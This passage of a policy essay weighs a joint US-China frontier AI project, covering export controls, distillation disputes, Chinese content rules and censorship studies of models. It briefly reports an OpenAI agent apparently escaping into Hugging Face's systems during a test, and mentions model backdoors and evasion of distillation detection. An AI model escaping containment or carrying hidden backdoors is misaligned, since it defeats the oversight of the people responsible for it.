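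Chinese officials present their country as one of two leaders in AI. *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026), a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, calls China and the United States "two global powerhouses" that should advance AI together. An offer of 28 per cent, or of late admission to someone else's project, would be hard to reconcile with that description.

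Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that he also urged countries to oppose putting one state's security above that of others. *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) interprets part of the speech as a criticism of American export controls. Xi also warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) link the phrase to a long-standing Chinese narrative about how the country suffered by missing earlier technological revolutions.

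That story supports self-reliance. A resolution that Xi and other top leaders drafted in 2024 aims to overcome "chokepoints", meaning technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off. The article in The Wire China also notes that Western governments left Chinese institutions out of their network of AI safety institutes, and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. When Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies this summer, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

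Chinese scholars who favour cooperation usually propose something much smaller than a joint laboratory. Xiao wants safe places, perhaps in third countries, where researchers from both sides can compare methods without risking their visas or careers. Zhang Yue, in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), lists safety, crisis communication, technical standards and scientific research. Neither discusses a junior place in an American-led project, and possibly nobody in Beijing has given the idea much thought. Their statements and their government's suggest that China would find such a place humiliating as well as risky.

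### Whether China would gain by waiting

China's shortage of compute is the strongest reason for it to accept a junior place. Chinese developers might gain more from a large delivery of chips than from any number of votes. Early delivery would also reduce the trust China needs, because it could keep the chips if the deal collapsed, which a promise of future supply would not allow. In Belfield's plan for controlling chips, only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced ones, so their access would depend on keeping that certification. Chinese leaders have spent years trying to escape that kind of dependence.

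A trailing power might also accept a junior place because it fears being left behind. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) now discuss AGI in public, and Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). If AI starts to do most AI research, a country with far more chips could pull ahead quickly, and China's bargaining position would shrink as Britain's did between 1941 and 1943. A government that expected this should accept a modest share now. The people who run China's AI companies seem to expect it, but it is much less clear that the country's political leaders do.

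China also has good reasons to wait. Its leaders may expect to close the gap of several months. As the gap narrows, they would risk more by trusting a partner, which is why two evenly matched states in the example each need to be 93 per cent sure of the other. Waiting a year or two might also bring a better offer.

Open models reduce what China loses by waiting. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, and developers around the world build on them, which earns China goodwill and influence without joining anyone's project. American companies have felt enough pressure to release open models as well. China would probably have to stop publishing its best models if it joined a project with exclusive rights. But open weights don't relieve the shortage of chips, and the best American models remain closed.

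For now, Beijing would probably refuse a junior place that required it to close its own frontier programme, because it would have very little to fall back on if the United States broke its promise. It might accept a junior place that let it keep that programme, as it did when it joined Europe's Galileo satellite navigation project while keeping its own, particularly if the offer included a large number of chips at the start. Washington would then be supplying chips to a partner that was still trying to overtake it.

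## National security objections in Washington and Beijing

An early delivery of chips might persuade Beijing to join a project, but the United States has been trying to keep China from getting advanced chips since October 2022. American security officials also object to sharing the rest of the technology, and Congress and successive presidents have turned many of their objections into law. Chinese officials likewise distrust American models and chips, and they limit what their own researchers and companies can take abroad.

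### What American officials fear

American officials argue that nobody can separate the civilian uses of advanced AI from the military ones. In a Federal Register rule on chip exports, the Commerce Department listed electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence, jamming and mass surveillance among the uses that concerned it. It also cited the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment, which found that China was pursuing AI for surveillance and for "intelligent weapons platforms". The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would train one base model for both countries, so it could not give China better medicines while withholding help with weapons.

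In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose advice to Congress is not binding, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were right that China was not racing towards AGI, the United States would have been the only government in the race the commission proposed.

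American companies' past dealings with China give some support to the fear that shared knowledge cannot be taken back. Bucknall and colleagues note that American firms set up joint ventures to reach Chinese customers, and that these ventures also significantly boosted China's technology industry, particularly in semiconductors.

Working side by side would create further risks, because Chinese staff would need access to code, training runs and probably the data centre. One of those staff could copy the model weights or plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that would let them into the system later.

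Congress has acted on a similar worry about space technology. The Wolf Amendment dates from 2011, and Congress renews it in the yearly bill funding NASA. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to plan or carry out any bilateral programme with China or a Chinese-owned company. It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors. Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, runs the White House office, so he could not use its budget to draft a proposal for a joint AI laboratory.

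The two agencies can get an exception if they certify, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on technology or information important to national or economic security. They could not honestly certify this for a project to share frontier AI. The exception has helped little even in space research, where Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* describes cooperation as completely stalled. But the clause names only these two agencies, so a president could give the planning to another department.

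Events in 2026 best support the objection that verification would be weak. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and sent agents to inspect the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026, and even then it cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). That case involved American chips in countries friendly to Washington, whereas inspectors under a treaty would have clearer rights but would be working inside China.

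A joint project might also make allies doubt American promises. Washington has pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict what their companies sell to Chinese chipmakers, and some senators want to compel them to match American rules. If the United States itself then supplied China, both governments could fairly ask why they had given up the sales. Taiwan, which relies on American support against China, would have more serious doubts. This is only a prediction, since no joint project exists. Some allies might even be relieved. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants in the chip controls.

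### Chips and blacklists

American export rules bar Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's newest line of chips, Blackwell, but may let them buy the H200, from the previous generation. A government memo reaffirmed the Blackwell ban in May, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The Commerce Department published its terms for H200 sales in the Federal Register (2026) in January. Officials now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave, and shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. China can therefore receive at most a third of the H200s going to the two countries, so an equal split of compute would break the limit even for these older chips.

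In November the department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. A joint laboratory in a neutral country would far exceed that if a Chinese company were a partner.

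The department also removed a separate export category for model weights. Biden's officials had created it in January 2025, and Trump's had said they would not enforce it. The government now controls chips much more closely than weights, although it can cut off the supply of chips and could never recall weights once exported. American companies still guard their best weights, mostly for their own reasons.

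The Commerce Department can also put a foreign company on its Entity List. American suppliers then need a licence to sell it almost anything, and the default is often to refuse one. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which companies to add. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. DeepSeek is one of the two companies that Goldstein and Salib suggest merging. If it were listed, OpenAI would need the government's permission to send it controlled software.

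Many members of Congress want to leave the president less room for such choices. In July lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Senate's version of the bill includes it, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The other two measures concern tracking chips after sale and pressing allies to match American controls.

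On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members want in the final defense package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If OVERWATCH becomes law, a president who wanted to send chips to a joint project would have to get the shipments past Congress.

### Investment, data and joint research

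Investment rules would block a merger between an American developer and a Chinese one. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from investing in Chinese businesses that train AI models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The ban also covers joint ventures. Chinese investors who wanted a stake in an American developer would probably face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews such deals for security risks.

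Training data would be another difficulty. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2025) prohibits or restricts transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to certain countries, including China. A joint laboratory would have to keep such data out of its training material or get permission to use it.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in January 2025. The Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would prohibit Americans from developing AI with Chinese organisations and stop trade in AI technology in both directions. It would rule out a joint laboratory, and probably much of the joint safety research that Bucknall and colleagues consider fairly low-risk.

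### The dispute over distillation

A joint project would give Chinese engineers access to knowledge that American officials now accuse them of stealing. In April 2026 Kratsios accused groups "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, Even Keel News (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify foreign companies that do this and authorise sanctions on them. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments, and China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

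The release of Kimi K3 in July made the dispute worse. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, switching its means of access to avoid detection. He also said that Moonshot had probably trained its models on barred Nvidia chips in Thailand. Bessent threatened sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026), and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW. The Commerce Department began a formal investigation into Chinese companies' access to chips. An official said that talk of putting Moonshot on the Entity List was preliminary (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

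Kratsios objected to covert, large-scale copying, but said that developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller, more efficient models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let Washington punish Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. A commentary from Fudan University predicts broader consequences, with future export controls and sanctions targeting models and algorithms more directly.

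Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture, according to DW (2026). A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July that the Americans had no evidence and were applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson added that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

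The ministry has a point about evidence, since Kratsios relied on information that outsiders cannot check. But its denial is hard to reconcile with a Reuters report from November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Z.ai's plans, who said that American safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model. The claim comes from one anonymous source and concerns Z.ai rather than Moonshot, but the safeguards would hardly affect a developer that did not use American models.

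### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese agencies also suspect foreign AI of hiding dangers. This year the China National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, according to Xiao. In July 2025 China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied existed. Chip tracking would make this suspicion harder to overcome. American lawmakers see it as a way to check where chips are, but Chinese officials could see it as a foreign device sending information from inside their data centres.

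Beijing also fears losing researchers and their knowledge. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly worried that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Xiao writes that researchers from the two countries have fewer and fewer chances to meet. A joint laboratory would need Chinese researchers to work alongside Americans for years, perhaps in the United States.

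Chinese companies need government permission to export certain technologies. In 2020 the government added some AI techniques to its list of restricted exports, including the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce said it would review whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China and by then based in Singapore, complied with such rules. Beijing may therefore still control a company's technology after the company moves abroad.

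China also has a blacklist. In June the ministry barred sales of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies, in response to an American list of Chinese military companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that the ban also applies to anyone abroad who passes such Chinese-made goods on to them, much as American chip rules apply to foreign resellers. The ten companies include drone makers, defence contractors and two rare-earth producers, but no frontier AI developer.

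Many Chinese officials doubt that Americans want cooperation for its own sake. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development and wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep the chip restrictions and slow China's progress. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering" and that Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". From Beijing's point of view this suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down together would favour whoever was ahead when it began.

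### Which rules would have to change

A joint laboratory that trained frontier models would require changes to most of these rules, whereas a dialogue or an incident channel requires none.

| Rule | What it would block | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf Amendment | Planning or funding by NASA or the White House science office | Congress, by authorising the project or dropping the clause |
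| US chip controls | Blackwell chips for a Chinese partner, and large-scale access from abroad | Commerce Department, with the Treasury and the National Security Council |
| Entity List | Controlled American technology for a listed partner | A committee of several departments |
| US investment limits | A joint venture to train frontier models | Treasury can exempt a deal; Congress put limits into law in December 2025 |
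| US data rule | Some personal data for training | Justice Department |
| Chinese technology export rules | Restricted algorithms and know-how leaving China | Commerce and science ministries |
| Chinese travel limits | Researchers working in the United States | Chinese government and Party authorities |

The table includes the Treasury and the National Security Council because they directed the November chip rule, which the Treasury also helped write, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that formally issues export rules, but it probably would not make the final decision on a joint project.

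A president could remove or work around most of the American barriers without a vote in Congress, though a treaty would require one. The next president could restore them just as easily, which gives Beijing another reason to insist on receiving chips early. Xi could probably lift the Chinese restrictions faster, but Washington would have no better guarantee that he would not reimpose them.

### Replies to the security objections

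Governments have sometimes let rivals see sensitive things because they feared an accidental war more than disclosure. Besides the weapon locks of the 1960s and the nuclear test measurements of 1988, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The host could inspect a visiting plane beforehand or supply its own, and the members agreed on the resolution of the cameras and other sensors. These rules let military officials limit what visitors learned without keeping them out. But the United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the next year.

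Rivals could also agree on ways to protect model weights without revealing them to each other. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to international encryption standards, which countries develop together while keeping their own systems secret. Encryption standards and Open Skies are better answers to the objection to inspectors than to the objection to a joint staff. Unlike an Open Skies crew, which did not need to know how the bases below worked, engineers building a model together have to see how it works.

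The American government already accepts some of the risks its officials describe. It allows H200 sales case by case, and it held back the DeepSeek listing to protect relations with Beijing. In November Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Washington already weighs security against trade and diplomacy, so it could also weigh security against the danger of an uncontrolled race. But sharing the best models would be much riskier than selling older chips or postponing a blacklist.

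Some critics think officials exaggerate the military danger. The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese companies building the most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that no Chinese military organisation would trust a foreign data centre with its secrets. This is a fair criticism of the controls on rented chips but a weaker argument for sharing models, because an army can use a model civilians built, particularly if it can run the weights on its own machines.

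If Chinese companies can distil American models and rent American chips, secrecy also protects less than it seems to, and the United States would give up less by sharing. But the recent controls seem to be slowing these companies down. Z.ai may not release its delayed model until 2027, and Moonshot expects that losing all its computing power abroad would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Those delays are about as long as most estimates of the entire American lead, so security officials will be reluctant to give up the controls just as they begin to work.

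Keeping the two countries' AI apart also reduces safety. Xiao describes a test in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. This did not require a joint laboratory, because Z.ai had already published the model. But if Washington had blocked Chinese models, as Trump threatened to do in July, the responders might not have been able to use it.

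## The Chinese Communist Party's demands on AI models

Even if both governments lifted their security restrictions, a joint laboratory would have to meet the Communist Party's rules on AI output before offering its model to the Chinese public. These rules are probably easier to satisfy than the export controls, because they apply mainly to public services and a developer can adapt the same model separately for each country. They become a bigger obstacle if Beijing wants a say in what data the shared model is trained on, or if Washington wants a veto over how Chinese engineers modify their copy.

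### What a public model must do in China

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven Chinese central government agencies issued in July 2023. AI services must "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism, freedom and democracy. The list is vague, so the bans that follow it matter more. A model must not produce content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. An American partner would object less to the same article's bans on obscenity and the promotion of terrorism.

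A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works. Companies and universities that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China are exempt.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives developers more specific targets. It took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but it is meant to support filing and testing, so a developer would be taking a risk by ignoring it. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The table lists the main requirements.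 The minimum numbers of test questions and keywords come from a compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions.

| Subject | What the standard asks of a developer |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Reject any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Foreign data | Combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data |
| Test questions | Keep a bank of at least 2,000 |
| Keywords | Keep a list of at least 10,000 |
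| Answers | At least 90% of a sample must be free of all 31 listed risks |
| Refusals | Refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content; answer all others |

The 90 per cent target applies to the model's own answers, before any filtering by other software. A developer therefore has to change the model itself, and the standard suggests doing so by fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples. But a model can still pass if one in ten of the sampled answers breaks the rules. CSET, the American research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and updating their models so quickly.

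China has expanded its AI rules since 2025. Developers have had to label AI-generated content since September of that year, and the newly amended Cybersecurity Law covers AI, according to *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, a Xinhua commentary by Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Officials may extend the rules further. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a People's Daily article published on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi (2026) called for safety requirements at every stage from research to a model's retirement, with entry rules for high-risk uses. Zhang heads a provincial academy and doesn't make national law, but if Beijing adopted the proposal, a joint laboratory might have to satisfy Chinese regulators long before it released anything.

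### Chen Yixin's warning

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. He listed six risks, with political risk first. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He was concerned that hostile forces could use it to produce rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale.

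In official Chinese usage, political security means above all the Party's hold on power. In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig (2026) introduces an English translation of Chen's article and describes the danger as one to the Party's "leadership and governing position". Chen's list of risks does not use that phrase in the Chinese text reprinted by the finance site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Under political security, Chen was warning about people who use AI against the Party, which is a different fear from AI escaping everyone's control.

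Two of his other risks bear more directly on a joint project. One is that Chinese users send sensitive material abroad when they enter it into foreign AI products. The other is that some countries use blacklists, export controls and closed models to hold others back. A shared model would ease the second problem but would worsen the first if it ran on foreign servers.

Chen also wants stronger security reviews and a new law covering both AI research and AI use, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He called for more Chinese work on chips and software, and for countries to share their technical achievements openly. He would presumably be more comfortable with a joint model that ran in China under Chinese supervision than with access to one in America.

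### Where the rules would affect a joint model

Training data could be the hardest issue to agree on. The Chinese standard covers pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a base model learns from a huge quantity of text. It treats a whole web domain as one source, so a foreign newspaper that often criticises Beijing could fail the 5 per cent test. If the laboratory left such sources out, the American version would lose them too, but if it kept them, the Chinese version would be trained on data that the standard tells developers to reject.

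Americans would have their own complaint about the training data. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Waight and colleagues, who found state-controlled media in the text used to train models. Training on this media can make a model more favourable to the leaders and institutions it promotes. American officials would want to know how much of it the Chinese partner was adding.

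Many developers write a document that describes how their model should behave and use it in training. The partners would also need to agree on such a document. Two versions of the model could each have their own, with different passages on politics, but both sides would probably want the same instructions on some subjects, such as letting people correct the model or switch it off.

A Chinese version of the model would have to withhold some information from users, while researchers trying to keep the AI under control would want it to disclose everything to them. Training a model to keep quiet about the Tiananmen killings of 1989 would not necessarily make it conceal a fault in its own code, but the laboratory would have to check that it did not start withholding other information.

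Refusals are easier, because each version of the model can refuse different requests. Monitoring users is a moral problem more than a technical one. Under the 2023 measures, providers must act against people who use AI for illegal activities, keep records and report to the authorities. In China, illegal activities could include political organising that is lawful in the United States. A Chinese operator could run the service on Chinese servers, so that American staff never handled the reports and the data stayed in the country, but the Americans would still have helped to build the model.

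Control over later changes would be harder to settle. When a Chinese provider finds illegal content in a model's output, it must stop the model from producing such content and correct the fault, for instance by retraining. Waiting for American approval each time would be impractical, so a Chinese operator would want the model weights and the freedom to change them. It could then also remove safeguards against cyberattacks or weapons work. The two governments could agree to test every new version together, but Chinese officials would probably not want Americans reviewing a list of politically sensitive corrections. The standard also calls for developers to check regularly for backdoors, which gives China another reason to want full access to the base model.

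### One base model, two versions

Goldstein and Salib propose fine-tuning the shared base model twice, once to fit each country's "political context and values." They do not say what data the base model would be trained on or who could alter the versions later. Their proposal depends on whether developers can add political restrictions to one version without damaging the other, and recent studies of Chinese models offer some evidence that they can.

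Liu and colleagues tested ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community. In one experiment they kept a political request the same but set it in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. In another experiment the researchers varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported or opposed the government. Helping people organise had the greater effect on refusals, and the models were more likely to refuse to help with mobilisation even when it was peaceful and supported the government.

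This matches what King and colleagues found on Chinese social media more than ten years ago, when censors targeted posts that might bring people together more than posts that criticised officials. It is also fairly encouraging for a two-version model, because the restrictions seem to follow a recognisable political pattern rather than simply reflecting general caution. The pattern is untidy, however. Chinese models also refused some plain criticism, although they could distinguish it from organising. In Chinese, they tended to change the subject instead of refusing. The overall difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included.

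Counting refusals also misses censorship by rewording and omission. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but substantial evidence of both. The model's written reasoning and final answers differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. One plausible explanation is that the model learned the facts in pre-training and later training taught it to leave them out of its answers. If so, an American version could skip that later training.

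The restrictions extend beyond a filter on the developer's website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan, cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. Liu and colleagues likewise found more refusals on China among models with published weights, although they could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the surrounding software. They tested only models that had already been fine-tuned, so their results cannot show whether the base models were affected.

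Retraining can remove at least some of the restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Goldstein and Salib have something similar in mind, except that the joint laboratory would start from a common base instead of a finished Chinese model.

An uncensored base model reassures Americans but should worry Beijing, because a user who gets past the fine-tuning can reach everything the Party wants to keep quiet. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick. A cautious Chinese regulator would therefore prefer a base model that was never trained on the forbidden material, and the two countries would again be in dispute over the shared training data.

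Chinese regulators already tolerate some bad answers, however, since the standard allows one in ten. Chinese companies may also be building on American models now. If Kratsios was right that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3, a model trained partly on an American model's outputs is already available in China. Two versions of one model are probably feasible, and the partners are more likely to disagree about who controls the fine-tuning than about whether it works.

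### Why the rules might not stop a deal

AI models built outside China also have political limits. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, used the six official languages of the UN to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. Models from every group refused some questions outright and left out or played down important facts in some answers, mostly in ways that suited the audience in the developer's own country.

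The US government also makes demands on AI models. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, as the administration understood those terms. The Chinese rules go much further, because they cover services to the whole public and carry penalties, while the American order covers only government purchases. But American negotiators could not easily claim that only China wanted to influence the model's output.

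Beijing's stated principles also allow two versions. Under China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws and not use the technology to interfere in its social system. An American version that criticised the Party would comply as long as it stayed out of China. Keeping it out would be difficult if the laboratory published the weights, so China would probably insist that the American version's weights not be published.

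China has accepted foreign technology on local terms before. Microsoft worked with a state-owned electronics group on an edition of Windows 10 for Chinese government users, and Apple stores Chinese customers' iCloud data with a company backed by the Guizhou provincial government. In both cases the foreign company changed the Chinese version and left its main product as it was. A joint laboratory would go further, because China would also help design the product used everywhere else.

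The laboratory might avoid most of the problem for its first few years. Under the current measures, it could train models, study their safety and use them for scientific research without filing anything, as long as it did not offer them to the Chinese public. The two governments could start with medicine or materials science and leave a public chatbot until later. This would work less well if China passed the broader law that Chen wants, or if the Chinese government expected a popular product in return for its money.

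The Party's fear of losing power might even make a joint project more attractive. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the Party worries mostly that AI could weaken its political control, and has said little about the pace of development that alarms American executives. But a government that wants to keep AI within strict political limits needs models that reliably follow instructions. Some of the research that would help with this would also help prevent a loss of control over AI, a danger that Chinese officials have begun to mention.

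However, a model that obeyed the Party more reliably would also be better at censorship and surveillance, and many Americans would not want to help build it. China's present tests also don't measure the kind of control that safety researchers care about most. The 31 risks concern training data and what a model produces, so a model could give acceptable answers to every question and still misbehave when it acts on its own. The day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration published a framework that covers autonomous agents and lists loss of control as a core risk, but developers have no legal duty to follow it.

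## Where the frontier AI companies stand

Private companies own most of the models a joint project would bring together and employ the people who know how to build them. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called for common safety standards and accepted that developers may need to slow down together. Joint development has much less support among them. OpenAI raised it in 2023 as one possibility but left it out of its main plans for 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still hopes for it, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips away from China.

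### OpenAI

*Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two of its other leaders, describes two ways to coordinate work on superintelligence. Major governments could set up a project "that many current efforts become part of", or developers could agree to limit how much the best AI improves each year. Altman and his colleagues also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect any effort above a certain level of capability or compute. Each country would still decide what an AI may say, which would suit the Chinese Communist Party.

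The first option is close to a joint project, but it took up only half a sentence. They did not say whether China would take part or what would happen to the companies' shareholders.

By June 2026 OpenAI's plans no longer included the project. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that coordinates the leading developers and can slow them down when necessary. They also reject a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability", a description that fits MAGIC, the proposed consortium with the sole right to build advanced AI. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory safety rules in the United States and compatible standards abroad, including shared rules on when to slow or stop development. He presents these safeguards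 as a foundation for American leadership.

Altman does want a deal with China. That month he said it would be a "wonderful accomplishment" if the US and China agreed on some shared standards and testing (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). By the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is a version of the second option from 2023.

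### Google DeepMind

Hassabis is the most sympathetic to joint development. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. He said he thought he would, and that he had long wanted an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states runs together. The best researchers would take "the final steps" to AGI there, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he said a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reprints the exchange from a newsletter by Robert Wright, who remarked that it was easy to say he would support a pause when nobody expected the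 other companies to agree.

The CERN idea also delays pooling until AGI is close. Companies would compete until then, and the leading company would have to give up its lead just when it was most valuable.

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a much more modest step, a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the industry funds to regulate American stockbrokers under government oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their best models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being released in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Its rules could cover foreign models, so DeepSeek might have to pass American tests, but Hassabis did not offer Beijing a role in running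 it. He hoped the body would lead to international standards.

Demis Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and other companies' leaders on his plan for a US-led watchdog, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that he and the other two leaders all favoured independent testing and a single body under American leadership. Amodei would go further and give a federal agency the power to block a release.

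### Anthropic

Amodei's position is the hardest to reconcile with pooling. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that export controls could create a margin of safety. If American developers had a two-year lead, he said, they might spend six months of it making sure their models were safe. But most estimates now put the lead at several months, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it.

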